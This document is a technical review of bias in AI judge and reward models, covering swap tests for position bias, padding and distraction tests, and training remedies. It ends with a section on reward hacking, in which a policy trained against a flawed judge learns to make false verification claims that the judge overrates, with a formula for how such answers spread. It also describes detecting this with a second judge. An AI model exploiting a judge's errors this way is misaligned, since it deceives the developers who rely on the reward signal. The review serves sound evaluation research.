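Training on both orders made no difference to the flip rate here. If the order is random, the better answer already comes first about half the time, so a judge gains no reward by relying on position. Adding the reverse order does not change that. On JudgeBench, flips fell from 32.9% to 27.7%, but that is a difference of only 18 out of 350 pairs.

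*ConsistRM* (2026) found something similar with a different training method. Its standard fine-tuning baseline improved position consistency by only 1.4 points. The paper suggests that on hard examples the model learns a shallow link between prompt and verdict.

A judge can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. EvalPlanner flips less often than any 8-billion-parameter J1 model in the table, but it has the lowest mean accuracy because it is wrong in both orders on more than a third of the pairs.

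The stricter consistency reward is 1 only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Under the ordinary reward, a judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random. Under the consistency reward, it gets 0, while random guessing averages 0.25.

This reward also has the weakness that it gives 0 both to a flipped pair and to a pair that is wrong in both orders. The judge therefore loses nothing by turning a flip into a consistent error, whereas under the ordinary reward it would lose credit for the one correct verdict.

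The results fit that description. The flip rate fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by about 5 points and the share judged wrongly in both rose by about 3, while mean accuracy fell by half a point. The formula fits the standard version less exactly. If every pair with exactly one correct verdict counted as a flip, the rise in consistent errors would be closer to 6 points. Either way, the reward made J1 more consistent without making it better at recognising correct answers. Each version comes from one training run, so the half-point loss is too small to show that the reward reduced accuracy.

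On JudgeBench, the consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%, a gain of 12 pairs. The standard 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 63.1% with the answers in their original order and 51.4% after the swap. With the consistency reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap stayed about the same size but changed direction, which suggests that the model still favoured one position, but now the opposite one. If the model had simply been guessing on the pairs where its verdict changed after the swap, the two accuracies would have been much closer in both versions.

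The J1 scores on other benchmarks come from the version trained on both orders, without the consistency reward. At 70 billion parameters, that version still changes its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Its starting model changed its verdict on about 31% of JudgeBench pairs in *JudgePanel*'s run. Training therefore probably reduced the bias, although the two runs used different sets of pairs and different prompts.

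### J1: scoring each answer separately

The third remedy, the pointwise J1, scores each answer in a separate prompt, so there is no order to affect the verdict. Scores can differ by as little as 0.1. During training, Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two prompts and rewarded the model if the better answer got the higher score. This required only a label for which answer was better, not a correct score for each.

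Swapping the answers cannot change these scores, but the judge can score both answers equally. If both February answers get an 8, the scores don't show which is better. The developers count these ties as failures, as they do the pairwise judge's flips. The last column below gives ties half credit, to match the half credit flips get in mean accuracy.

| Model and test | Pairwise: right in both | Pairwise: mean accuracy | Pointwise: right | Pointwise: tied | Pointwise: ties as half |
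|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPE Correctness | 30.2 | 54.4 | 42.9 | 25.1 | 55.5 |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | 39.1 | 58.8 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| J1 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JudgeBench | 32.3 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| J1 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B gets 46.3% when it scores each answer separately, with no training as a judge. The standard J1 8B, trained from the same model on both answer orders, gets 42.0% as a pairwise judge, so on this measure changing the format helped more than reinforcement learning did.

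Much of that advantage disappears once flips and ties get half credit. The pairwise and pointwise versions of J1 8B then score 58.8% and 58.5% on PPE Correctness, so the pointwise version is no better at recognising the correct answer. It gives a firm verdict on many pairs where the pairwise version would flip, and a good part of those verdicts are wrong. It scores the wrong answer higher on about 37% of the pairs, while the pairwise version is wrong in both orders on about 24%. A developer who runs the pairwise version in both orders can at least see from a flip that the verdict is unreliable, but has no such sign when the pointwise scores are wrong.

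Ties also lower accuracy in some uses. On PPE's human preference pairs, the pointwise J1 70B scores only 50.6%, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise version. Averaging the scores from 32 separate judgments makes exact ties less common and raises accuracy to 65.1%. On PPE Correctness, the same averaging raises the pointwise J1 70B from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the 73.7% that the pairwise version reaches by majority vote over 32 judgments with the answers in one order. To get this result, the developer has to run the pointwise model 32 times on every answer.

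*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) confirms with other models that scoring each answer separately nearly eliminates order effects. When the answers were swapped, a reward model that scored this way changed its verdict on 0.19% of pairs, compared with 21.9% for a generative judge.

### JudgeLRM: fewer flips and a new preference

Chen and colleagues, who developed JudgeLRM, ran a swap test on held-out pairs from JudgeLM's dataset. They classed a flip as towards the first answer if the judge preferred whichever answer came first, and as towards the second if it preferred whichever came second.

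| Judge | Consistent | Flipped towards first | Flipped towards second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model | 77.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 3.0, towards first |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 84.5 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.7, towards second |
| JudgeLM | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 | 13.1, towards first |
| GPT-4 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.5, towards first |

JudgeLRM gives the same verdict after the answers are swapped on more pairs than its starting model does, by 7.4 percentage points. All of the improvement comes from flips towards the first answer, which fell by more than half, while flips towards the second stayed at about 10%. The developers describe the result as "more balanced", but the gap between the two kinds of flip, which is their measure of balance, grew. The starting model favoured the first answer by 3.04 points, and JudgeLRM favours the second by 4.72.

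If the test has 5,000 pairs, like JudgeLM's test set, chance could just about explain the growth in the gap, but the reversal is far too large to be chance. JudgeLRM probably did not learn the new preference from GPT-4, which supplied its labels and slightly favours the first answer. The preference could have come from a training set in which the better answer was more often second.

This test measures only whether verdicts agree, not how many of the newly consistent ones are correct. It also uses the kind of pairs JudgeLRM trained on. In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues ran JudgeLRM on their harder ReasoningJudgeBench, where it was consistent on 54.3% of pairs, below the 57.8% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

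JudgeLRM's formatting problems again distort the figures in this rival's baseline run. The figures imply a mean accuracy of about 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They therefore don't prove that JudgeLRM has a stronger position bias on hard questions, but they leave its 84.5% without support outside the developers' own test.

### J4R: comparing verdicts across both orders

Xu and colleagues changed GRPO itself. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts. It compares each judgment only with others that saw the answers in the same order, even if the training data contains both. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO, treats the two orders as versions of one problem. It samples 16 judgments in each order and gives every judgment an advantage with two parts:

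A = (r − mean of all 32) ÷ (standard deviation of all 32) + (r − mean of its own 16) ÷ (standard deviation of its own 16)

The first part matters most when the bias is strongest. Suppose a judge always picks the first February answer. With the correct answer first, all 16 verdicts earn 1, and with it second, all 16 earn 0. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from groups this uniform. Over all 32 judgments, however, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training now pushes against the bias. (The calculation leaves out a smaller reward for correct formatting.)

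The second part keeps rare successes from being undervalued. Suppose the judge is right 14 times out of 16 when the correct answer comes first and 4 times out of 16 when it comes second. Training should encourage those 4 verdicts most. Each gets an advantage of +1.73 when compared with the 16 verdicts with the same answer order, but only +0.88 when compared with all 32. Training with only the comparison over all 32 left position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench unchanged at 49.1%.

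The team compared its method with simpler ways of handling answer order, starting from the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger in each case. The table adds the mean accuracy derived from the formula.

| Further training | Training time | JudgeBench: right in both | Flipped | Mean | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | Flipped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1 | 31.1 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 53.4 |
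| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 1× | 52.0 | 26.6 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 24.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders | 2× | 51.7 | 22.3 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 22.1 | 53.0 |
| Equivalent Initial State GRPO (J4R) | 1× | 56.9 | 18.9 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 54.8 |

J4R has the fewest flips and the highest position-consistent accuracy on both tests, without the extra training time that duplicating every pair requires. The improvement depends on the number of judgments sampled per pair. With 16 or 24 instead of 32, position-consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench stayed at about 41%, no better than ordinary GRPO on balanced data.

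Mean accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench rose by only 1.4 points, while position-consistent accuracy rose by 7.3. The share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped fell by about 12 points, of which roughly 7 became consistently correct and 5 consistently wrong. As with J1's consistency reward, most of the gain is in consistency rather than accuracy.

Greater consistency is still useful in practice. A developer who runs both orders and keeps only the pairs on which the verdicts agree can keep more pairs, with about the same accuracy. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the verdicts agreed on 69% of pairs before J4R's training and 81% afterwards, and the accuracy of those verdicts went from 55% to 56%. On JudgeBench, agreement also rose from 69% to 81%, while accuracy fell from 71% to 70%.

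### RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM

RM-R1's developers do not appear to have published their own swap test. The best evidence on RM-R1 again comes from Xu and colleagues, who measured its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench. The table combines that consistency with position-consistent accuracy to give all three shares.

| Judge | Right in both | Flipped | Wrong in both | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
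| RM-R1 14B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 60.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | 46.4 | 33.7 | 20.0 | 63.2 |
| CompassJudger 32B | 46.5 | 26.0 | 27.5 | 59.5 |
| J4R 7B | 45.0 | 19.5 | 35.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 72.1 |

RM-R1 32B changes its verdict on about a third of the pairs when the answers are swapped, and CompassJudger on about a quarter. In a single order, RM-R1's accuracy is about 4 points higher, a difference a little larger than sampling error. Its long reasoning does seem to find more correct answers, but its verdict depends on the order often enough to cancel the advantage, leaving the two models with equal position-consistent accuracy.

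The contrast is sharper with J4R, which is within 1.5 points of RM-R1 on position-consistent accuracy but about 8 points behind on mean accuracy. J4R is wrong in both orders on more than a third of the pairs, and RM-R1 on a fifth. Which judge is better depends on how a developer uses it. RM-R1 is more accurate when the developer collects one verdict per pair in a random order. If the developer collects verdicts in both orders and discards disagreements, J4R keeps more pairs, but its agreed verdicts are right 56% of the time, compared with 70% for RM-R1.

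These calculations assume that nearly all of RM-R1's verdicts were readable, because the formatting problems noted earlier concerned only its 7-billion-parameter version. The J4R team is a rival to RM-R1's, but the split favours RM-R1 more than do the accuracy figures the team emphasised.

The shuffling described earlier helps DeepSeek-GRM only when a developer adds up many of its judgments. There seems to be no published swap test of the model. *JudgePanel* includes DeepSeek-GRM and JudgeLRM in its accuracy comparison but leaves both out of its swap results. No team without a competing model appears to have run a swap test on any of the four judges.

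### What a flip reveals

Xu and colleagues interpret inconsistency as a sign that a judge is guessing. They compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three tests that require little reasoning, and found consistency lowest on JudgeBench, the hardest of the four. Judges change their verdict more often on difficult questions when the answers are swapped, but that alone does not show that they are guessing.

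The accuracy figures in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) give little support to the guessing explanation. For the four judges it tested on JudgeBench, the verdict in the first order was correct on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, compared with 60–69% of those that did not. The 47–51% range follows almost entirely from the definition of a flip. On a flipped pair with one correct answer, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy averaged over both orders has to be 50%, whether the judge guessed or reasoned well in one order and was misled in the other.

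*Tampered ML* (2026) tested the explanation more directly. It asked models to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. When a model picked the original in only one of the two orders, a separate model compared the first model's reasons with a description of the flaw. Among the more capable models, the reasons identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases. The figure was 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had one of the most visible position effects, and 75.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

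So a judge can find the decisive error with the answers in one order and still reverse its verdict when they are swapped. These reasons were graded by a language model that had been shown the flaw, which may have inflated the grades, and none of the four reward models was tested. But the result makes RM-R1's pattern on ReasoningJudgeBench easier to understand, since good reasoning and a high flip rate can occur in the same judge.

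Developers can also deal with flips when they use a judge. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each new answer with a reference answer in both orders. The new answer earns half a point for each order in which it wins, so a flip counts as a tie. When they build preference pairs for training, they keep only pairs on which the two verdicts agree. Both methods double the number of judgments and stop a position preference from deciding the outcome, but neither catches the pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, which is about one pair in six for J1 70B on PPE Correctness.

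## Padding and irrelevant content: direct tests of length and distraction bias

Swapping two answers changes only their order, so it gives a clean test of position bias. Length is harder to isolate because adding words can also change an answer's content. A direct test therefore adds words that carry no new information, or an irrelevant passage, and checks whether the judge changes its verdict.

No team appears to have published a direct test of length or distraction bias in DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 or JudgeLRM. The available evidence comes from the models these four were trained from, a similar judge trained with reinforcement learning, and scalar reward models.

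### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose a tester adds this sentence to the polished, wrong answer about February 2100: "To put it another way, the month will have one more day than usual, as in any leap year." The sentence repeats the error, so the plain answer is still better. If a judge chose the plain answer before the addition and the polished one after it, either the padding or chance changed its verdict.

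Now suppose a judge reads 100 pairs twice, first as they are and then with the wrong answer padded. Its developer runs the test before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original pairs | 70 | 80 |
| Right at first, wrong after padding | 21 | 24 |
| Wrong at first, right after padding | 3 | 2 |
| Right on the padded pairs | 52 | 58 |
| Share of correct verdicts lost to padding | 30% | 30% |

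Training raises accuracy by 10 points on the original pairs and by 6 on the padded ones, but padding still reverses 30% of the correct verdicts. A benchmark with only one version of each pair would show the improvement but not that the bias is unchanged.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced JudgeBiasBench and used it to test two scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. They were almost equally accurate on the original pairs of the length test, at 84.2% and 84.5%. When the wrong answer was lengthened, the first lost 15.5% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 38.2%.

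The team built the length test from pairs of answers with human preference labels. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, keeping the content as close to the original as possible. A stronger Gemini model then judged the new pairs, and the team kept the 291 out of 500 where its choice still matched the human label. Two annotators checked 16 of these and found that the preferred answer was still better in all of them.

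JudgeBiasBench's main measure is the share of correct verdicts lost when an answer is altered, which includes verdicts that change by chance. A judge that chose at random would lose 50% of its correct verdicts without any bias. A judge that samples its text will also change some verdicts when given the same pair again. Chance should produce about as many changes from wrong to right as from right to wrong, while a bias towards the altered answer produces more changes from right to wrong than the reverse.

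The team therefore counted changes in both directions. Across the benchmark's twelve biases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed 886 verdicts from right to wrong and 416 from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares two such counts, b and c, using the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c). Here it is about 169, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The bias is real, but close to half of the 886 changes from right to wrong could be ordinary inconsistency.

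Across the nine biases that apply to scalar models, the first Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. A scalar model gives the same response the same score each time, so chance cannot explain the 243 corrections. Either the rewriting altered more than the intended feature, or the model sometimes gives a response a lower score for having that feature.

### EvalBiasBench and the OffsetBias pairs

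Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built an earlier test set, EvalBiasBench, along with the 8,504 training pairs that RM-R1's developers later used. They ran several judges on existing tests, looked for patterns in the mistakes, and then tried further examples of each pattern. They kept a pattern if most judges fell for it. The result is 80 pairs covering six types of bias:

- Length: the judge prefers the longer answer.
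- Concreteness: it trusts citations, numbers and technical terms.
- Empty reference: the user asks for a summary but supplies no text, and the judge prefers an invented summary to a request for the text.
- Content continuation: it prefers an answer that carries on the user's text instead of following the instruction.
- Nested instruction: it prefers an answer to a question inside the supplied text.
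- Familiar knowledge: it prefers a common fact or idiom to an answer that fits the request.

The team also found that accuracy fell noticeably once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, so they kept the two answers within that ratio in the other five types.

EvalBiasBench measures plain accuracy and does not pair each example with an unbiased version, so a wrong verdict may come from the bias or from a failure to understand the question. JudgeBiasBench makes this objection to the familiar-knowledge type, which it classes as error rather than bias. The set is also small, with about 13 pairs per type on average, so one changed verdict moves a type's score by 7 or 8 points.

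The OffsetBias training pairs come from two methods. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction and answered it, producing a well-written answer to the wrong question. A weaker model or an existing dataset supplied the good answer to the original instruction. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact, a missing part or an irrelevant addition. The team then removed the pairs that two judges both got right, keeping only those that misled at least one of them.

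Park and colleagues used fine-tuning without reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B as a judge on 268,000 human preference examples, with and without the OffsetBias pairs. Adding the OffsetBias pairs raised the judge's EvalBiasBench score from 66.3% (53 pairs correct) to 85.0% (68 pairs correct).

EvalBiasBench is a weak test of generalisation for RM-R1 because the same team made the benchmark and the OffsetBias pairs that RM-R1 trained on, targeting the same biases in both. Those pairs alone raised an ordinary fine-tuned judge's score by 19 points, so if RM-R1 scored 85%, the pairs could explain the result without any contribution from reasoning. Separating the two effects would require a version of RM-R1 trained without the OffsetBias pairs, a verdict-only version trained with them, and padded pairs from another source. EvalBiasBench would not be entirely new to J1 either, because J1's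 WildChat pairs also use a good answer to an altered request as the wrong answer.

On JudgeBiasBench, which another team built, adding the OffsetBias pairs to the training data of two scalar models reduced the share of correct verdicts lost from 33.3% to 29.6% for one and from 31.2% to 27.7% for the other. The team's own pairs, which target the benchmark's twelve biases, cut the first model's figure to 14.4% with the same training objective. The OffsetBias results are baselines run by a competing team, whose pairs have the same advantage on JudgeBiasBench that the OffsetBias pairs have on EvalBiasBench. Still, the results suggest that the OffsetBias pairs do not protect against a broad range of biases.

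### The nearest available results

JudgeBiasBench covers 18 judges, but none of the four reasoning reward models. It does include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for JudgeLRM 7B and one of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models. This model lost 36.2% of its correct verdicts in the length test. Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for the smaller J1, lost 31.6% across all twelve biases combined. Both figures measure bias before the reward-model training, so they don't show how much remains after it.

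The benchmark also includes JudgeLM, which was trained on the dataset that JudgeLRM's developers reused. JudgeLM lost 59.1% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer was made longer. But it was right on only 53% of the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts were probably lucky and would have changed on a second reading even if the wrong answer had stayed the same length. The loss is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4's scores in the dataset favour long answers.

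RM-R1's drop from normal to hard accuracy on RM-Bench comes closer to a direct test, but the benchmark's detailed answers add real content as well as length. A better test is technically feasible, since other teams have already run RM-R1, JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM on correctness benchmarks and could run them on padded pairs in the same way.

The best substitute is a judge that JudgeBiasBench trained with a method close to RM-R1's. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of judgments written by GPT-4o, then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for bad formatting. JudgeBiasBench trained this judge with and without pairs aimed at the twelve biases, and also fine-tuned a judge on the OffsetBias pairs without reinforcement learning. The table also shows how accuracy changed when the biases were introduced.

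| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RM-Bench | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Change | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 71.8 | 61.4 | −10.4 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning with OffsetBias pairs | 62.9 | 74.8 | 66.9 | −7.9 | 20.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no bias pairs | 61.8 | 73.1 | 64.9 | −8.2 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with bias pairs | 59.3 | 72.1 | 77.4 | +5.3 | 10.8 |

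Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the RM-Bench score by 16 points. Over the same training, the share of correct verdicts that the biases turned wrong fell by about a quarter, from 26.9% to 20.7%. This drop probably overstates the effect on bias, because the number of verdicts that changed from wrong to right also fell, as it would if the judge had simply become less likely to change its verdicts. The biases lowered the untrained judge's accuracy by 10.4 points and the trained judge's by 8.2.

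A 2.2-point difference is too small to mean much. When the team varied the proportion of bias pairs from one in five to one in two, the change in accuracy ranged from +0.2 to +8.9 points with no clear trend. So a judge can improve greatly on RM-Bench while its sensitivity to added cues stays about the same. Training with bias pairs made the big difference to that sensitivity, and the judge trained with them scored slightly lower on RM-Bench than the one trained without them.

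Written reasoning seems to matter less than the bias pairs used in training. The team replaced GPT-4o's judgments in the imitation stage with verdicts without reasoning, then applied the same reinforcement learning with bias pairs. The resulting judge lost 14.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 10.8% to 14.1% for judges that first imitated the reasoning of one of three stronger models. Scalar models trained on the bias pairs lost 12.2% and 9.3%, although three of the twelve biases do not apply to them.

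The developers ran all of these tests themselves, once per setting. The results pool twelve biases, and only 291 of the 4,504 pairs test length, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning reduced length bias in particular.

### Overcorrection in trained judges and scalar models

In the last row of the table, the judge trained with bias pairs became 5.3 points more accurate when a misleading cue was added to the wrong answer. This is odd because a judge unaffected by the cue would be equally accurate with or without it.

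The training data may explain this. The team asked GPT-4o for flawed answers that emphasised a particular feature, such as length or confident wording, and always used these as the rejected answers. A judge could earn its reward by learning that the feature marks a bad answer. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made some errors easier to see.

JudgeBiasBench cannot distinguish these explanations because its length test lengthens only wrong answers. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would keep all its correct verdicts on this test. To detect a bias toward shorter answers, a tester has to pad correct answers as well.

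*One Bias After Another* tests five scalar reward models for length bias. The team had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset 100 times each and picked one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. Llama then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

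All five models showed a statistically significant difference. The oldest, a DeBERTa-based model, performed at chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but picked the correct one at a high rate when it was longer. It was rewarding length and could not judge the mathematics. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was wordy. The team traces this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers.

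These newer models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and the RewardBench 2 team, and most were near the top of current rankings. Better data has therefore not removed length bias from scalar models, and has reversed it in some of them. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models also lost 12.5% and 15.5% of their correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench's length test, where a bias toward shorter answers would have helped them. The direction of the bias may depend on the task, or the rewriting may have caused some of those losses.

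Hedging, as well as length, still sways these models. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, average accuracy fell by 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge, although the hedged version is more honest.

The team could remove part of the length bias without retraining. It recorded each model's internal activations on long and short correct solutions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. Before the model computed its score, the team subtracted the component of the activation h that lay along this direction:

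h′ = h − (p · h)p

This narrowed the gap between long and short solutions in both kinds of model without lowering their accuracy on the short ones. The same approach worked for hedging but did little to reduce sycophancy or the preference for a particular language model's writing style. It acts on the activation from which a scalar model computes its score, so it can't be applied directly to a generative judge, which writes hundreds of words before its verdict.

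RM-R1 could also have a reverse bias, because in its OffsetBias training pairs the answer with the features that judges tend to like is always the wrong one. The rest of its training data may balance this, but only a test that pads correct answers would show whether it does.

### Irrelevant sentences

Distraction tests also need two versions. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to the correct answer in one version and to the wrong answer in the other. They measured accuracy and the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the addition. They tested on four sets of preference pairs and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and averaged the results over three runs.

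On one of the preference sets, GPT-4o was right on 80% of the original pairs, 56% when the distracting sentence was attached to the correct answer, and 89% when it was attached to the wrong one. The model marked down whichever answer carried the sentence. If the team had added it only to wrong answers, the distraction would have looked like an improvement. The robustness rate alone would not have shown the direction of the effect, because it counts every changed judgment as a failure, even a change from wrong to right.

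*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests distraction by adding an irrelevant statement about the assistant, for example that Assistant A volunteers at an animal shelter. Such a statement has no bearing on the quality of the answer, whereas a stray remark about hiking inside the answer could arguably make it slightly worse and justify a lower score. To test padding, the paper uses a language model to make the rejected answer wordier on questions with checkable solutions. Both tests count the verdicts that stay the same after the change.

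Results for general-purpose reasoning models are mixed. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning turned on, padding left 83.5% of verdicts unchanged, up from 73.9% with it off, and an irrelevant sentence left 93.8% unchanged, up from 89.2%. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one preference set still fell from 68% to 56% when Wang's team attached a distraction to the correct answer.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that five of the nine tests it takes from an older benchmark do not apply to reward models that score each answer separately, because those tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. For example, a test that uses a sentence about Assistant A would not work on the pointwise J1, but it would work on the pairwise J1, RM-R1, JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM.

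RM-R1's result would be particularly interesting because the model may have learned to mark down an answer for a stray sentence. Its training data includes the OffsetBias pairs, where an irrelevant addition is one of the deliberate flaws. Penalizing the addition is reasonable when two answers are otherwise equal, but not when the other answer is wrong.

The nearest result for a model trained with reinforcement learning comes from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *JudgeLRM*. It tests Qwen models that choose between a right and a wrong option, not a reward model. The team added a made-up majority opinion to each training question, such as a claim that 90% of people choose one option. The claim supported the correct option in half of the questions, so a model that followed it would be right only half the time.

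GRPO training then rewarded correct choices. When the claim was wrong, the model got a bonus γ₁ for choosing correctly and a penalty of the same size for following the claim. When the claim was correct, the model got no bonus for choosing correctly but a penalty γ₂ for contradicting the claim. The team argues that the best strategy is therefore to ignore the claim.

That holds for questions the model can solve. On a question it cannot solve, guessing gets an average reward of 0.5 − γ₂/4, and always contradicting the claim gets 0.5 + (γ₁ − γ₂)/2. Contradicting gets the higher reward whenever γ₁ is more than half of γ₂, so this reward could also produce a reverse bias. The trained Qwen3-4B showed no sign of one. It was right 78% of the time when the majority supported the correct option and 69% when it supported the wrong one, so it still leaned slightly towards the majority.

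The team then tested the model on distractions, which it had not seen in training:

| Qwen3-4B | No distraction | Distraction favours the right option | Distraction favours the wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.2 | 78.8 | 45.9 | 32.9 |
| Untrained, with a warning in the prompt | 40.9 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.4 | 71.5 | 75.2 | −3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.8 | 81.7 | 73.9 | 7.8 |

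Reinforcement learning reduced the effect of the distraction from 33 points to 8, even though the model had trained only on majority opinions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did at least as well on this measure, so the balanced data may explain more of the reduction than the training method does. But reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy without distractions and left more verdicts unchanged when the distraction favoured the wrong option (70% compared with 63%). The model's developers measured these results on 246 validation questions from the same subjects as the training set, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

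A developer could also balance the training data for length by padding the better answer in a random half of the pairs and the worse answer in the other half, so that neither choosing the longer answer nor avoiding it would improve the model's reward. This is the closest equivalent to showing each pair in both orders. None of the four teams describes doing it.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

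Warnings against length bias like those in J1's and JudgeLRM's prompts are older than either model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the standard prompt for MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models. That prompt includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Like JudgeLRM's prompt, it also has the judge credit answers for their level of detail.

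No published experiment seems to have removed the length warning from the prompt of any of the four models and counted how many verdicts change after padding. Tests of other warnings have had mixed results. The system prompt in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* warns about majority opinion, authority, position and distraction, but not length. Averaged over five models, it raised accuracy by 19 points on preference pairs with a false majority opinion, and by 14 points on chemistry questions with a false claim from an expert. On chemistry questions with a false majority opinion, it lowered accuracy by 2 points.

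The warning in the table above did not help. The difference between helpful and misleading distractions grew from 33 to 38 points in Qwen3-4B and from 9 to 16 in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, though with 246 questions those increases could be chance. The warning also cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy without any distraction from 66% to 41%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A result that low suggests the longer prompt led to unreadable answers, so the run is poor evidence about warnings in general.

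## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

The tests in the previous sections give the judge a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy (the language model being trained) writes new answers at every step. If the judge overrates one kind of answer, the policy tends to write more answers of that kind, even if the benchmark contained almost none.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

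Suppose a judge errs on 2% of ordinary pairs, but picks the bad answer 90% of the time when that answer ends by claiming that someone checked it against an official source. If such answers appear in one benchmark pair out of 1,000, the judge's accuracy is 0.999 × 98% + 0.001 × 10%, or 97.9%, compared with 98.0% without this weakness. A benchmark the size of RM-Bench would contain about 12 of these pairs, and one the size of JudgeBench probably none.

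Now suppose a developer uses this judge to train a policy, and the judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. Ordinary answers win half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while bad answers with the false claim earn 0.9. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for where training with a KL penalty ends up:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(reward ÷ β)

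Here β is the weight of the penalty. If a policy starts by making the false claim in 1 of every 1,000 answers, training raises that share to 5% when β is 0.1 and to 75% when β is 0.05. Without a penalty, the share would approach 100%. The judge's benchmark score is 97.9% in every case.

Experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) showed only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

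A developer can detect the problem by grading the policy with something other than the judge that trains it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. A judge that is always one point too strict lowers every score by one point, which cannot make its scores fall over time while the other judge's rise. Diverging scores therefore suggest reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward by exploiting the training judge's errors.

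On tasks with checkable results, a program can replace the stronger judge. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports such a test for models that operate desktop applications. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose 25.0 points more when measured by a judge called CUAJudge than when measured by the program. The gap was 4.2 points for SeekJudge, the paper's own judge, and 2.9 for another judge, OS-Themis. The same amount of training can therefore expose much more error in one judge than in another.

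### Length bias that appears during training

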